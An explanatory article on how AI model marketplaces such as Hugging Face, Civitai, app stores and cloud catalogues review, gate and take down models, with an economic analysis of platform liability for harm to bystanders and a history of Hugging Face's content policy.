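# Safety review and gatekeeping by marketplaces that distribute AI models

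## How AI models reach developers and users through marketplaces

A model marketplace is a platform where some parties list AI models, or products built on them, and others download, run or buy them. It need not charge money. Hugging Face, the best-known open marketplace, lists more than 3 million models. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had more than 18 million users when he announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy it (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). Other marketplaces include Civitai, a community site for image generation, the app stores on Apple and Android phones, and the model catalogues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer their cloud computing customers.

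In nearly all of these marketplaces, a company that did not build the model chooses what to list and on what terms. It can examine a model before anyone uses it, or wait for complaints. How much those choices matter depends on whether the company gives users a file, a web page or a finished app.

### What a marketplace delivers

Training a model means adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces the right outputs. The finished weights can be stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of that file can run the model on their own hardware and alter it, without further help from the developer or the site that supplied the file.

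People often alter existing models. In May 2026, Hugging Face added a switch to its models page that hides everything derived from another model (Hugging Face, 2026). There are several kinds of derivatives. A finetune is a model trained further on new examples. A merge blends the weights of two or more models into one. A quantization is the same model with its numbers rounded off so it runs on cheaper machines. An adapter is a small add-on file that changes what a larger model produces, for example so that it draws a particular person or imitates a particular painter.

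Many people call adapters LoRAs, after low-rank adaptation, a common way of making them. Hobbyists can make so many because the method trains and stores far fewer weights than ordinary retraining. For example, one table in a large model might hold 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. Ordinary retraining would change the whole table, and the trainer would have to store and share all of it again. Low-rank adaptation leaves the table unchanged and learns two smaller ones, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Multiplying these together gives a table of the original shape, which the software adds to the original when the model runs. The two smaller tables hold 131,072 weights in total, 1/128 as many as the original, so the file is quick to upload and easy to share.

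Many users never handle model files. Some use a hosted demo, a web page where a visitor types a request and a model running on someone else's computers answers it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* reports 2 million such apps on the site, called Spaces. Programmers more often use an API, a connection through which their software sends requests to a remote model and receives the results. Running a trained model is called "inference", so companies that sell this service are called inference providers.

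Finished apps are furthest from the raw model file. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting whole AI systems, model code makes up only a small fraction of a working system, and the rest is interfaces, infrastructure and guardrails. Someone reviewing a photo-editing app can therefore use it and see what the developer meant it for, while someone reviewing only the underlying weights lacks the interface that would show this.

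### Four kinds of marketplace

*AI Exchange Platforms* (2025) surveys sites where people trade or share AI models. It sorts the sites mainly by business model, into general marketplaces, specialised marketplaces, complementary platforms and open research platforms. For safety, it is more useful to sort them by what the operator delivers and what it can still do after delivery.

| Kind of marketplace | Who lists | Who uses | Who pays | What the operator still controls after delivery |
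|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open host (Hugging Face) | Anyone with an account, from students to large AI companies | Developers, researchers, businesses | Basic use is free; heavy users and businesses pay for computing and extra services | Nothing over a downloaded file. It can filter or switch off demos and models on its own machines |
| Specialist community site (Civitai) | Mostly hobbyists, with image models and adapters | Hobbyists who download files or make images on the site | Users who buy memberships or credits | Nothing over a downloaded file. It can block requests and images when users generate on the site |
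| App store (Apple's App Store, Google Play) | Registered app developers | Phone owners | Users pay for some apps and features, and the store takes a commission; many apps are free | New installations, updates and payments through the store. An installed app usually stays on the phone |
| Cloud catalogue (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | The cloud company and model developers it has dealings with | Businesses and their programmers | Business customers, usually according to use | Nearly everything while the model runs as the cloud company's service: access, filters, monitoring, withdrawal |

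These kinds of marketplace overlap. Hugging Face both distributes model files and runs models, so it keeps full control over the models it runs but none over the files people download. Many AI apps send each request to the developer's server, so the developer, but not the app store, can change or stop the model after the app is installed. OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers customised versions of ChatGPT, is an app store whose operator also runs the model behind every listing.

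Marketplaces of the same kind also differ in size and in how carefully they vet models. The two specialised marketplaces in *AI Exchange Platforms* both offered medical models and were very small. They relied on internal review, outside authorities or peer review to vouch for a model, and customers had to contact the vendor before getting access. Two sites are too few to generalise from, but this procedure seems impractical for a site with millions of listings.

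Cloud catalogues add their own controls to the model developer's. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models while they run, describes a request sent through such a platform as subject to both parties' rules, so the customer does not get anything that either party forbids. The developer cannot turn off the cloud company's monitoring, and customers may encounter a filter that they can neither adjust nor appeal against.

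### Downloaded files and hosted models

When an operator runs a model on its own machines and learns that the model produces something unlawful, it can add a filter for every user the same day. It can also search whatever logs it keeps for people who have exploited the flaw and close their accounts. If the problem proves worse than it first looked, the operator can switch the model off.

If users download a model, the marketplace operator can take down its page, but the copies they already have will still work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes keeping the most capable models off public download, lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A host can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Anyone who has one can retrain the model, remove its safety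 mechanisms, build it into other software and pass it on, and the developer may never find out. Filters shipped with the weights do not help much because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, anyone running the model can leave them off.

Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), a person who uploads to a public page grants every other user a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use, reproduce and modify the upload. If that person later closes their account, the company tries to delete the account's pages within 90 days but does not delete other users' copies.

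Takedown is still useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on risks from general-purpose AI, acknowledges that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a released model, but calls removal from the big hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. These users may not look for another copy, as a more determined person would. How well takedown works depends a good deal on speed. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe a case in which users had downloaded models before the host removed them.

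Developers have partial substitutes for direct monitoring. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions watermarks in a model's output and fingerprints in its weights, though both are harder to maintain once other people have the model file. It also suggests tracking publicly released derivatives and watching for abuse of comparable hosted models, which may indicate how people are using downloaded ones. A marketplace is well placed to track derivatives because many appear on the same site as the original, but it will miss those that people keep private.

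The properties that make downloadable models impossible to recall are closely related to the ones people want. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list by Kapoor and colleagues (2024) of five properties that distinguish downloadable weights. Three of them attract users: broader access, easier customisation, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally. The other two are that nobody can withdraw the model and nobody can monitor its use. For example, a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside server can run a downloaded model in its own building, where nobody else can see how it is used.

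### What an operator can do

Operators have roughly ten levers, given here in the order in which a listing would meet them.

- Listing rules set out what uploaders may offer and what they must disclose. The other levers mostly serve to enforce them.
- Identity checks on uploaders range from a working email address to company registration papers. Hugging Face asks for an email address, a username and a full name. A store that pays its sellers also learns where to send the money.
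- Pre-listing review means checking a product before it becomes available, as app stores do.
- Automated scanning runs software over uploads to look for malicious code, banned words in a title, or sample pictures that match known abuse material. It is cheap per file and finds only what leaves a trace in the file or on the page.
- Gating makes users log in, accept terms or obtain approval before they can get a model. On Hugging Face the model's author sets the gate. By default, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, anyone who agrees to share a username and email address gets the files at once, though the author can choose to approve each request by hand. An author can also cut a user off later, which stops new downloads and does nothing about old ones.
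- Search ranking decides how many people come across a listing. An operator can push a model down the results, or out of them, without deleting it. Hugging Face reserves this power in its content policy under the word "unranking", as ConductAtlas (2026), in *Hugging Face may unrank Content*, records.
- Filters on hosted use check what a user asks for, what the model returns, or both.
- Removal of payment stops a seller from earning through the site, whether or not the listing stays up.
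- Takedown removes the listing. Many sites practise notice and takedown: they leave a product up until someone reports it and then decide. On Hugging Face, a report against a model's page opens a public discussion there, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.
- Account bans remove the uploader. They are only as strong as the identity checks, because a banned person with a fresh email address can often come back.

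Gorwa and Veale also discuss licences, which developers can attach to a model to forbid certain uses. A marketplace can display the licence and act on breaches it learns about. Gorwa and Veale regard the industry's practices, including licences, as important but limited, which seems right because anyone can run a model file in private.

These controls differ more in when they act than in how strict they are. If a model runs only on the operator's machines, a late decision to restrict it still protects everyone from then on. When people can download the model, they make more copies each day until it is taken down, and later decisions don't affect those copies. Controls that act before or at the moment of download therefore matter most for downloadable models.

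### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Gorwa and Veale argue that AI models are among the hardest things any platform has had to moderate, because a model can contain content and is also an open-ended tool. By contrast, a video stays the same over time and for every viewer, so a moderator can watch it and settle a complaint with one decision, and software can recognise exact copies when somebody uploads them again.

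Some AI models can reproduce passages or pictures from their training data almost exactly when given the right prompt, even though they don't store the data as separate files. A model trained on private medical notes or unlawful images may therefore contain some of that material, but a moderator who opened the model file would see only numbers.

The same image model can illustrate a children's book or make a sexual picture of a real classmate, and its file does not show which use it is meant for. A reviewer has to run the model on chosen prompts and judge the outputs, and a clean result shows only that those prompts produced nothing bad. The next user may try other prompts or add an adapter that the reviewer never saw. Banned models are also hard to recognise when someone uploads them again. Exact file matching finds identical copies, but it fails if someone changes a single weight, which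 leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

Narrow tools are easier to judge than broad ones. A general language model has so many legitimate uses that a marketplace needs a very strong reason to ban it. An adapter that only reproduces one private woman's face raises an obvious question about her consent, but a reviewer cannot answer it from the file alone, because she may have made the adapter herself.

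Reviewers often can't rely on the uploader's description of a model, because more than half of the pages on Hugging Face have incomplete documentation, according to *Blueprints of Trust*. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face wrote that foreseeing the harm a model might do requires in-depth analysis, even more than it does for static content.

### Bystander harm and public goods

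A listed model can harm the person who downloads it, for instance when the file hides malicious code. It can also harm bystanders, people who are neither buyer nor seller, which economists call a negative externality. For example, a nudify app can turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image, harming a woman who had no part in the deal between the app's developer and its user. Such pictures are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. A pensioner who loses her savings to a caller with a cloned voice is also a bystander, though the harm is very different and may be much harder to trace to a particular listing.

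A published safety test of a widely copied model is a public good, because every marketplace that lists the model can use the result whether or not it paid for the testing. Each marketplace is therefore tempted to leave the cost to others.

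## What a marketplace gains and loses by enforcing safety

Even a marketplace that cares only about profit has some reasons to keep dangerous products out, but it also has reasons to leave them up. Which reasons are stronger depends largely on whether the people at risk are its own customers.

### Reasons to enforce

Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, ask what online shops and social networks would do if they were not legally liable for what other people post. A shop has much more reason to keep out goods that would hurt its buyers if it expects those buyers to return. Developers use model hosts repeatedly, so a host whose files infected their computers would soon lose them. Uploaders would then leave too, since they want an audience.

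Businesses that pay a model host for computing probably want it to enforce strict rules across its whole site, since a scandal at the host would embarrass them too. Advertisers on family video sites similarly press for strict rules because they don't want their brands to appear beside vile content.

A marketplace also depends on suppliers that can cut it off. Lefouili and Madio give the example of Parler, a social network with almost no moderation. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Google and Apple dropped Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Payment companies have similar power over any site that accepts cards, and they have used it on Civitai.

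A marketplace also risks losing in court. American judges disagree about whether Amazon is responsible for what other companies sell through its site. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) contrasts *Oberdorf v. Amazon*, in which the court held that Amazon could count as the seller of a defective product, with *McMillan v. Amazon*, in which the court held that under Texas law it could not. The law firm Buchalter (2026) says that California's courts are expanding platforms' liability and that much depends on how involved the platform was in getting the product to the buyer. These cases concern physical goods such as laptop batteries, so they are only a rough guide to a model host's liability.

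### Reasons to leave products up

The same case law can discourage review, because a marketplace that inspects every model may look more like a seller. *Marketplace for AI Models* (2020) suggests that an AI marketplace could minimise its liability by not strictly controlling its sellers, so that courts keep treating it as only a platform.

Review is also expensive. Spending ten minutes on each of Hugging Face's 3 million models would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year, and new uploads would keep arriving. Software review is much cheaper per file but misses more problems. Either method will sometimes reject a harmless product, and its developer may publish later work elsewhere.

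A marketplace that bans a popular product loses the fees from its sales. Lefouili and Madio give the example of cheap imitations of branded shoes. The buyers know the shoes are fake and are happy with the price, so only the brand's owner loses. A marketplace that earns most of its money from imitations won't want to remove them. A nudify app is similar because the customer gets what he paid for and the person in the picture is harmed.

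Commissions can also discourage laxity. A platform that earns a commission may be tempted to exaggerate how trustworthy its sellers are, but *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) uses a mathematical model of buyers, sellers and ratings to show that honest sellers can bear a high commission only if accurate ratings distinguish them from dishonest ones. In the model, a platform that wants to charge more therefore has to keep its ratings accurate.

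Finally, a strict marketplace may lose users and uploaders to a rival with looser rules. If the banned product finds just as many users there, the strict marketplace has given up revenue and prevented little harm.

Apart from legal risk, a marketplace's reasons to enforce safety all depend on people who can take their business elsewhere, which bystanders can't do. Lefouili and Madio conclude that a platform ignores harm to outsiders when it decides how carefully to screen, so it may screen less than would be best for society.

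### A platform with safe and harmful sellers

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2025) work out how large this gap is and what would close it. They imagine a platform that connects sellers with users and charges the seller a price, p, for each interaction, such as a sale or an ad display. Each seller knows whether it is safe or harmful, but the platform doesn't. Harmful sellers gain more from each interaction, perhaps because they cut corners, but they cause harm so often that society would be better off without them.

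The platform also chooses its audit effort, e, the probability that it detects and blocks any given harmful seller. The cost of auditing rises steeply as e approaches 1, so the platform never catches every harmful seller.

The platform first announces p and e, and sellers then decide whether to join. The platform audits those that join and blocks the harmful ones it finds. The remaining sellers interact with users, and some interactions cause harm. The victims sue, and the court may order the seller, the platform or both to pay damages, up to the full value of the harm. In the basic version, the victims have no say in the interactions. Hua and Spier mainly have in mind people who see fraudulent advertisements on a social network, but they note that the analysis would be the same for bystanders.

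The platform can keep harmful sellers out by raising the price it charges sellers or by auditing. Raising the price is cheaper, but it works only if harmful sellers are willing to pay less than safe ones. They are when courts can collect enough from sellers, because a harmful seller then expects to owe much more in damages. But many sellers are judgment-proof, meaning that they can't pay for the harm they cause or are out of reach of the courts. Harmful sellers then gain more from joining than safe ones do, so any price that drove them away would drive safe sellers away first, and the platform can keep them out only by auditing.

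Whether it wants to audit depends on what a harmful seller is worth to it:

profit from each harmful interaction = p − (probability of harm × damages the platform must pay)

If the platform pays no damages, it earns p from a harmful seller and loses p by blocking that seller. It therefore audits no one, even if auditing is cheap and effective. Telling the platform more about the danger would not help, because a lack of information is not what stops it from auditing.

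### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a platform has 100 sellers, five of them harmful, and each seller has one interaction. A harmful seller gains 10 from its interaction and causes harm of 100 with probability 0.5. A safe seller gains 8 and causes the same harm with probability 0.05. Sellers pay no damages. Auditing that catches a share e of the harmful sellers costs −ln(1 − e) − e per seller, or about 0.19 to catch half of them, 1.40 to catch 90% and 3.62 to catch 99%.

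The platform sets the price at 8 because the 95 safe sellers would leave at any higher price. Harmful sellers also pay 8 and keep 2.

A harmful interaction produces a gain of 10 and an expected harm of 50, a net loss of 40. Because 5% of sellers are harmful, extra effort saves 0.05 × 40 = 2 per seller per unit of e. The cost of extra effort, from the formula above, is e/(1 − e). The best outcome for everyone combined therefore comes from raising effort until e/(1 − e) = 2, which gives e = 2/3, or about 67%.

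The platform does a different sum. If it must pay w each time harm occurs, a harmful interaction costs it 0.5w in expected damages and brings in 8, so it chooses e to satisfy

0.05 × (0.5w − 8) = e/(1 − e)

With no liability, the left side is negative and the platform's effort is 0. Effort stays at 0 until liability, w, passes 16, when a harmful seller stops being profitable. At w = 50, the left side is 0.85 and effort is about 46%. At w = 96, the left side is 2 and the platform chooses the socially best effort of 67%.

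The best liability is slightly below the full harm of 100 because a blocked seller loses the 2 it would have kept, a loss to society that the platform doesn't take into account. Counting the seller's profits makes little difference here, though many people would object to counting them at all when the seller offers a nudify app. Leaving out the whole gain of 10 raises the best effort only to about 71%.

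The platform has good reason to oppose such a law, because its profit falls from 800 with no liability to about 194 at w = 96. Most of that loss, 456, is compensation for accidents caused by the safe sellers, which auditing could not prevent in this example.

Making sellers pay for even a small part of the harm they cause changes the result. Suppose courts could collect 6 from the seller for each harm of 100. A harmful seller would expect to pay 3, so joining would be worth 7 to it, compared with 7.70 to a safe seller. The platform could charge 7 and keep everybody, earning 700, or charge 7.70 and keep only the 95 safe sellers, earning 731.50. It would choose the higher fee, which would exclude every harmful seller without the platform auditing anyone or being liable itself. This suggests that checking sellers' identities, so that victims can find and sue them, could be quite valuable on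 marketplaces that charge fees.

Auditing mistakes weaken the platform's incentive to audit. Suppose that for every harmful seller it catches, it blocks one safe seller by accident. At w = 50, the effort it chooses falls from 46% to about 37%, though the socially best effort falls only from 67% to 65%. The platform loses 5.50 in profit on each blocked safe seller, while society loses only 3 because even safe sellers do some harm. Hua and Spier find the same pattern and conclude that liability should be at least as high when auditing is error-prone, contrary to the common argument that unreliable filters are a reason to be lenient with platforms.

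### When buyers bear the harm

Hua and Spier also consider platforms where users decide whether to buy. If users know that some products are dangerous, they pay less for every product. Sellers can then afford only a smaller fee, and the platform's revenue falls. Auditing raises what users will pay, so the platform may audit even without the threat of liability.

In the example, suppose that buyers bear all the harm and can observe how carefully the platform audits. With no liability, the platform's audit effort is about 68%, slightly more than the social optimum. If buyers take into account only half the harm, because they underestimate it or because the other half falls on bystanders, effort is about 46%, the same as when bystanders bore the harm and the platform was liable for half. If buyers take none of it into account, effort is 0 again.

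| Who bears the harm | Damages the platform pays per harm of 100 | Price per interaction | Audit effort | Harmful sellers left, out of 5 | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders | 0 | 8 | 0% | 5 | 800 |
| Bystanders | 50 | 8 | 46% | 2.7 | 461 |
| Bystanders | 96 | 8 | 67% | 1.7 | 194 |
| Buyers, who observe the auditing | 0 | 2.25 | 68% | 1.6 | 172 |
| Buyers, who take account of half the harm and observe the auditing | 0 | 4.88 | 46% | 2.7 | 461 |
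| Buyers, who cannot observe the auditing | 0 | 0.75 | 0% | 5 | 75 |

In the last row, buyers bear all the harm and know it, yet the platform does no auditing. Buyers can't see how much it audits, so they wouldn't pay more if it audited more. They expect it not to audit and pay less as a result. The platform earns a profit of 75, when it could have earned 172 by auditing in a way that buyers could check. A marketplace whose own users are at risk therefore has a commercial reason to publish its scan results or let outsiders inspect its review.

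This suggests that a model host will work harder against malicious code than against sexual deepfakes. Developers fear malicious code on their own machines, and a host can display a scan result beside each file. Someone looking for an adapter that makes fake nude images of a classmate is in no danger from it and would not pay more for a site that had removed it.

### Safety as a public good

Hua and Spier's basic model has one platform, but AI models have many possible hosts, and what one host achieves can depend on the others. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguishes three ways separate efforts can combine into a public good. In the standard case, the efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort determines how much everybody gets, as when a flood comes in over the lowest stretch of a wall. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort matters.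 A published safety test is close to best-shot, since one good test is enough.

If the people who want a dangerous file are willing to search everywhere, blocking it is close to a weakest-link problem, because they need only one host that carries it. Suppose that ten hosts each independently block the file with probability 0.9. The probability that all ten block it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If one host improves to 0.99, this rises only to about 38%, and if that host becomes perfect, to about 39%. If all ten hosts reach 0.99, it rises to about 90%.

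In the ten-host example, a given improvement is worth most at the least careful host, but improvements at other hosts also help. Under Hirshleifer's pure weakest-link rule, only an improvement by the worst host would achieve anything. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) analyses a broader family of "weaker-link" cases, of which Hirshleifer's rule is the extreme.

Hirshleifer found that shortfalls are milder under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, because a contributor who slacks off can't rely on the others to make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this experimentally and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot.

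Hosts don't all care equally about safety. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian studies computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's efforts. Each person weighs the benefit of a working system against the cost of their own effort. When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. When it depends on the lowest effort, known as the weakest-link case, the person with the lowest ratio determines the result, because nobody gains from doing more than that person does.

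For example, suppose that one host values success at 10 and another values it at 2, that each unit of effort costs either host 1, and that effort x brings success with probability 1 − exp(−x). If their efforts add up, the host that values success more makes all the effort, and the probability of success is 90%, close to the 92% that would be best for the two hosts combined. Under the weakest-link rule, the probability is only 50%, though 83% would be best for them combined. These figures also leave out losses to bystanders, which the hosts might ignore. Some hosts attract users by listing what others ban, so they have a reason to want the collective effort to fail.

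Varian also finds that if participants' costs differ at random, adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the worst of twenty is usually worse than the worst of five. Anyone can start a site that hosts model files, so this is a serious problem for any plan that needs every host to take part.

Many people don't search everywhere. Some try one site and give up, or never learn that a tool exists because it isn't on the site they use. A host can therefore reduce misuse even if other hosts do nothing. Suppose 1,000 people want a certain abusive adapter, and only one of ten hosts tries to block it, succeeding with probability 0.9. That host stops no one if everyone searches all ten sites, but it stops 90 people on average if each person tries only one site and they are spread evenly.

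Both kinds of people exist, and the mixture probably differs by type of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removal from big hosts deters many casual users, which fits the additive case, and making sexual images of an acquaintance seems to be fairly casual misuse. A group that wants help with a weapon would presumably search much harder. For such a group, the least careful host matters most, and even perfect enforcement at the popular sites might accomplish little.

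### Large hosts and small ones

A dominant host can prevent much more casual misuse than a small one. If 600 of those 1,000 people go straight to the largest site, blocking the adapter there with probability 0.9 stops 540 of them, while a site that only 20 of them visit can stop 18. The large host can also spread the fixed cost of building a detection system over far more listings, and it is less likely to lose uploaders to rivals with looser rules because uploaders want to be where the audience is.

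A large host may be able to enforce safety rules without wanting to. Lefouili and Madio point out that a platform that sellers can't do without can impose strict rules on them, but if users are also locked in, they can't credibly threaten to leave when it neglects their safety. Once a platform reaches a critical size, it may see little reason to spend more on monitoring.

A larger marketplace can also have more customers among the people harmed by what it distributes. On a very large shopping site, most brand owners harmed by counterfeits also sell there, so the site has some reason to protect them. In contrast, most victims of hate speech on a small extremist network have never used it. Most people depicted in sexual deepfakes are not customers of a model host, even one that dominates among developers. They may well be customers of Apple or Google, since nearly everyone with a smartphone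 uses an app store, but few would change phones because of an app that somebody else installed.

Competition also has mixed effects. Hua and Spier extend their model to two platforms that compete for users, where each user joins one platform and sellers can join both. Each platform still tends to audit too little because it ignores part of the benefit to users, but fierce competition can make it audit too much. Hua and Spier find that liability can correct these distortions, and that the best level of liability may be lower than for a monopoly. Users in this version care about safety when choosing a platform. When bystanders bear the harm, users have no such preference, and competition is more likely to favor the marketplace that has fewer restrictions.

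A dominant host therefore has more reason than a small one to act when its own users are at risk, when much of the misuse is casual, or when regulators, journalists or business customers will hold it responsible for what happens on its site. The last probably matters most for harm to bystanders. A reporter looking into deepfake tools will start with a site that readers have heard of. Small sites escape this attention, which is unfortunate because their safety enforcement is the weakest.

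### When the law should make a gatekeeper liable

Legal scholars have long debated when to penalise someone who did not commit an offence but could have prevented it. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) considers accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, among other cases, and gives four conditions for imposing such liability. The misconduct must be serious and impossible to deter with practicable penalties on the wrongdoers. The gatekeeper must lack adequate private incentives to prevent it. The gatekeeper must be able to prevent it reliably, whatever other options the wrongdoers have. And legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

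Marketplaces that list tools for sexual deepfakes appear to meet the first two conditions, since the developers are often anonymous or abroad and the customers aren't the victims. The other two are harder to meet. An operator that runs a model itself can reliably stop people from using it there, but a host of downloadable files can't stop anyone from getting the same file from another site. Misuse is easy to detect in an app that advertises undressing and hard to detect in a general language model. Kraakman's conditions thus favour liability for narrow abusive products, especially finished apps and hosted services, much more than for general-purpose weights.

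Liability can also be strict, so that the operator pays for harm however careful it was, or based on negligence, so that it pays only if it fell short of a standard of care. Varian shows that strict liability generally fails in weakest-link cases, where everyone's effort is necessary, because whoever receives the compensation no longer loses from a failure and stops making an effort. A negligence rule avoids this because each party can escape payment by meeting the standard, which also gives them all a level to aim for. Marketplaces would mostly compensate bystanders rather than one another, so the objection to strict liability is weaker here, but a common standard would still be useful to hosts that don't know how much the others are doing.

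Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, find that either rule can lead a platform to take the right precautions, and that the rules differ mainly in how many consumers take part. If the platform charges consumers and the victims are bystanders, more consumers take part under negligence. If the service is free, participation is the same under both rules, so the choice might matter little to an open host's users.

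### How liability can make products less safe

In other economists' models, holding platforms liable backfires. Yasui (2022), in *欠陥商品に対するプラットフォームの損害賠償責任に関する経済学的分析*, a Japanese presentation on liability for defective goods, explains how. When the platform isn't liable, buyers avoid sellers with a bad reputation or insist on a low price, so sellers invest in safety to protect their reputations. When the platform must compensate them, buyers worry less about whom they buy from. If the platform can't screen out unsafe goods in advance, sellers can then sell just as much without paying for safety.

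*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) considers a platform that can choose how to split liability with its sellers. The platform chooses to bear none, because taking on liability would reduce the sellers' investment in safety. A law that forces it to bear some can leave consumers better or worse off. They are more likely to benefit if the platform has little market power or faces competition, and less likely if its sellers are judgment-proof. But when the platform can invest in screening out judgment-proof sellers, liability encourages it to do so, and the gains from regulation increase. *Platform Liability with Reputational Sanctions* also finds that liability can both encourage and discourage investment in safety.

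Yasui and Zennyo disagree with Hua and Spier largely because they make different assumptions about sellers. Hua and Spier's sellers are either safe or harmful from the start, so the platform's only task is to keep the harmful ones out. In Yasui's and Zennyo's models, a seller can make its product safer by spending more, and platform liability can weaken the seller's incentive to do so.

AI marketplaces have both kinds of seller. A company that publishes a language model can test it more thoroughly or add better safeguards, and its business customers may become less demanding if the marketplace promises to cover their losses. Yasui's warning applies to that case, but hardly to a nudify app, whose developer can't make it safe without removing the feature people pay for. Compensating the woman in the picture doesn't make customers less careful either, because they were never worried about her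 safety. Hua and Spier's assumptions seem closer to the truth for this kind of harm to bystanders.

### Where AI models fit the theory badly

A banned AI model can move to another host, whereas Hua and Spier assume that harmful sellers disappear once the platform blocks them. Suppose that half of the harmful interactions the platform blocks in the worked example happen elsewhere anyway. Blocking then prevents an average loss of 20 instead of 40, the best effort falls from 67% to 50%, and the right liability falls from 96 to 56. A law that binds only some hosts should arguably require less of them than one that binds them all, unless their example or testing helps change what the other hosts do.

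The theory also assumes that a victim can show which product caused the harm. Someone who finds a fake nude picture of herself usually can't tell which model produced it, let alone where the person who made it downloaded the model. If only one victim in five could trace the harm to the platform, a liability of 96 would have the effect of about 19, and effort would drop from 67% to about 7%. Tracing is much easier when the model runs on a hosted service that keeps logs.

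Timing matters more for model weights than it does in Hua and Spier's setup, where the platform audits before any interaction takes place and earns a fee from each interaction. A model host may act only after people have copies, and each copy can produce any number of images without earning the host anything. This makes the expected harm from a single download uncertain, and a court would struggle to decide how much of it the host should pay for.

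Dividing sellers into safe and harmful works tolerably for products with one purpose, but poorly for a general image model that has both safe and harmful uses. The host has to accept the whole model, refuse it or restrict access to it.

The other difficulty is that Hua and Spier assume the platform earns enough from its sellers to stay in business even when it is liable. Open hosts let people upload and download most models for free, so they have no fee income from which to pay damages. At a liability of 50 in the worked example, even the safe sellers cost the platform 2.50 each, or 237.50 for all 95. A platform that charges fees can raise them to cover this, but a free host would have to find the money elsewhere, begin charging hobbyists and students, or accept uploads only from organisations it trusts. Many harmless models would then lose their host along with the harmful ones.

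## Hugging Face: an open host that reviews after upload

Hugging Face lets almost anyone with an account publish models, and its staff mostly review an upload only after someone complains about it. The company has steadily added rules since 2021 but has enforced them inconsistently, even on demos that run on its own machines.

### From the 2021 terms to a content policy

Hugging Face launched its hosting service without terms of service, community guidelines or a content policy, according to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. Its first terms, from May 2021, prohibited unlawful or misleading uploads and let the company remove, at its sole discretion, anything it had "a concern" about.

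In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, further trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, an anonymous forum notorious for hate speech. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run a chatbot, which posted more than 30,000 messages to the same board before he shut it off. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers. A graduate student tried the demo four times with harmless tweets and got a racial slur in one reply and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another.

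Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion on the model's page. He disliked the experiment but was willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the browser demo and one-click deployment. These changes would have kept the model available to researchers, such as those building hate-speech detectors, while making it harder for people without technical skills to use. The staff eventually decided to block access completely, though one user objected that "a model is a tool".

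Hugging Face published a content policy that August with guidelines for comments and discussions. For models and datasets, it only invited public feedback and gave no principles for judging them, so it would not have settled the GPT-4chan dispute. A revision in June 2023 applied one list of restricted content to everything on the site. The list included sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows, all sexual content involving minors, harassment, malware, and code designed to break into computers. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it, and how people had used it.

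Gorwa and Veale point out that a host can judge a model by what its developer intended, by misuse the host has learned about, or by what people are likely to do with it. Hugging Face's list mixes these tests. Some entries cover content "designed" or "created for" a purpose, and others cover content that harms people, whatever its purpose. Intent takes the least effort to check because a moderator can read the title and description, but it is also the easiest to hide, since an uploader can write a blander description.

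The current policy, which ConductAtlas dates to April 2025, keeps this approach and lets the company moderate content that isn't on the list. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), later announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. The terms now require all account holders to take steps against the misuse of their models for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce these terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. This gives the company a legal reason to protect bystanders where it has little commercial reason to. The new duty is narrow and does not cover sexual deepfakes of adults.

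### What happens between upload and removal

When someone uploads a model, software scans the files for malicious code. Hugging Face largely leaves judgments about the model's purpose to the uploader, who is supposed to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading it. The uploader can also add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which helps people avoid unwanted sexual or violent material.

After that, much of the review depends on whether anyone complains. According to Hugging Face's documentation, reporting a model opens a public discussion, while reporting a comment notifies the moderation team. A public discussion works well for a dispute about a missing licence, but if a woman uses one to report an adapter that makes sexual images of her, she draws attention to the file. She can email the company instead.

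In its 2023 policy announcement, Hugging Face said that it wanted users and authors to resolve conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary". If staff intervene, they can ask the uploader for changes, rank the model lower in search results, add the tag themselves, disable access or suspend the account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company by email.

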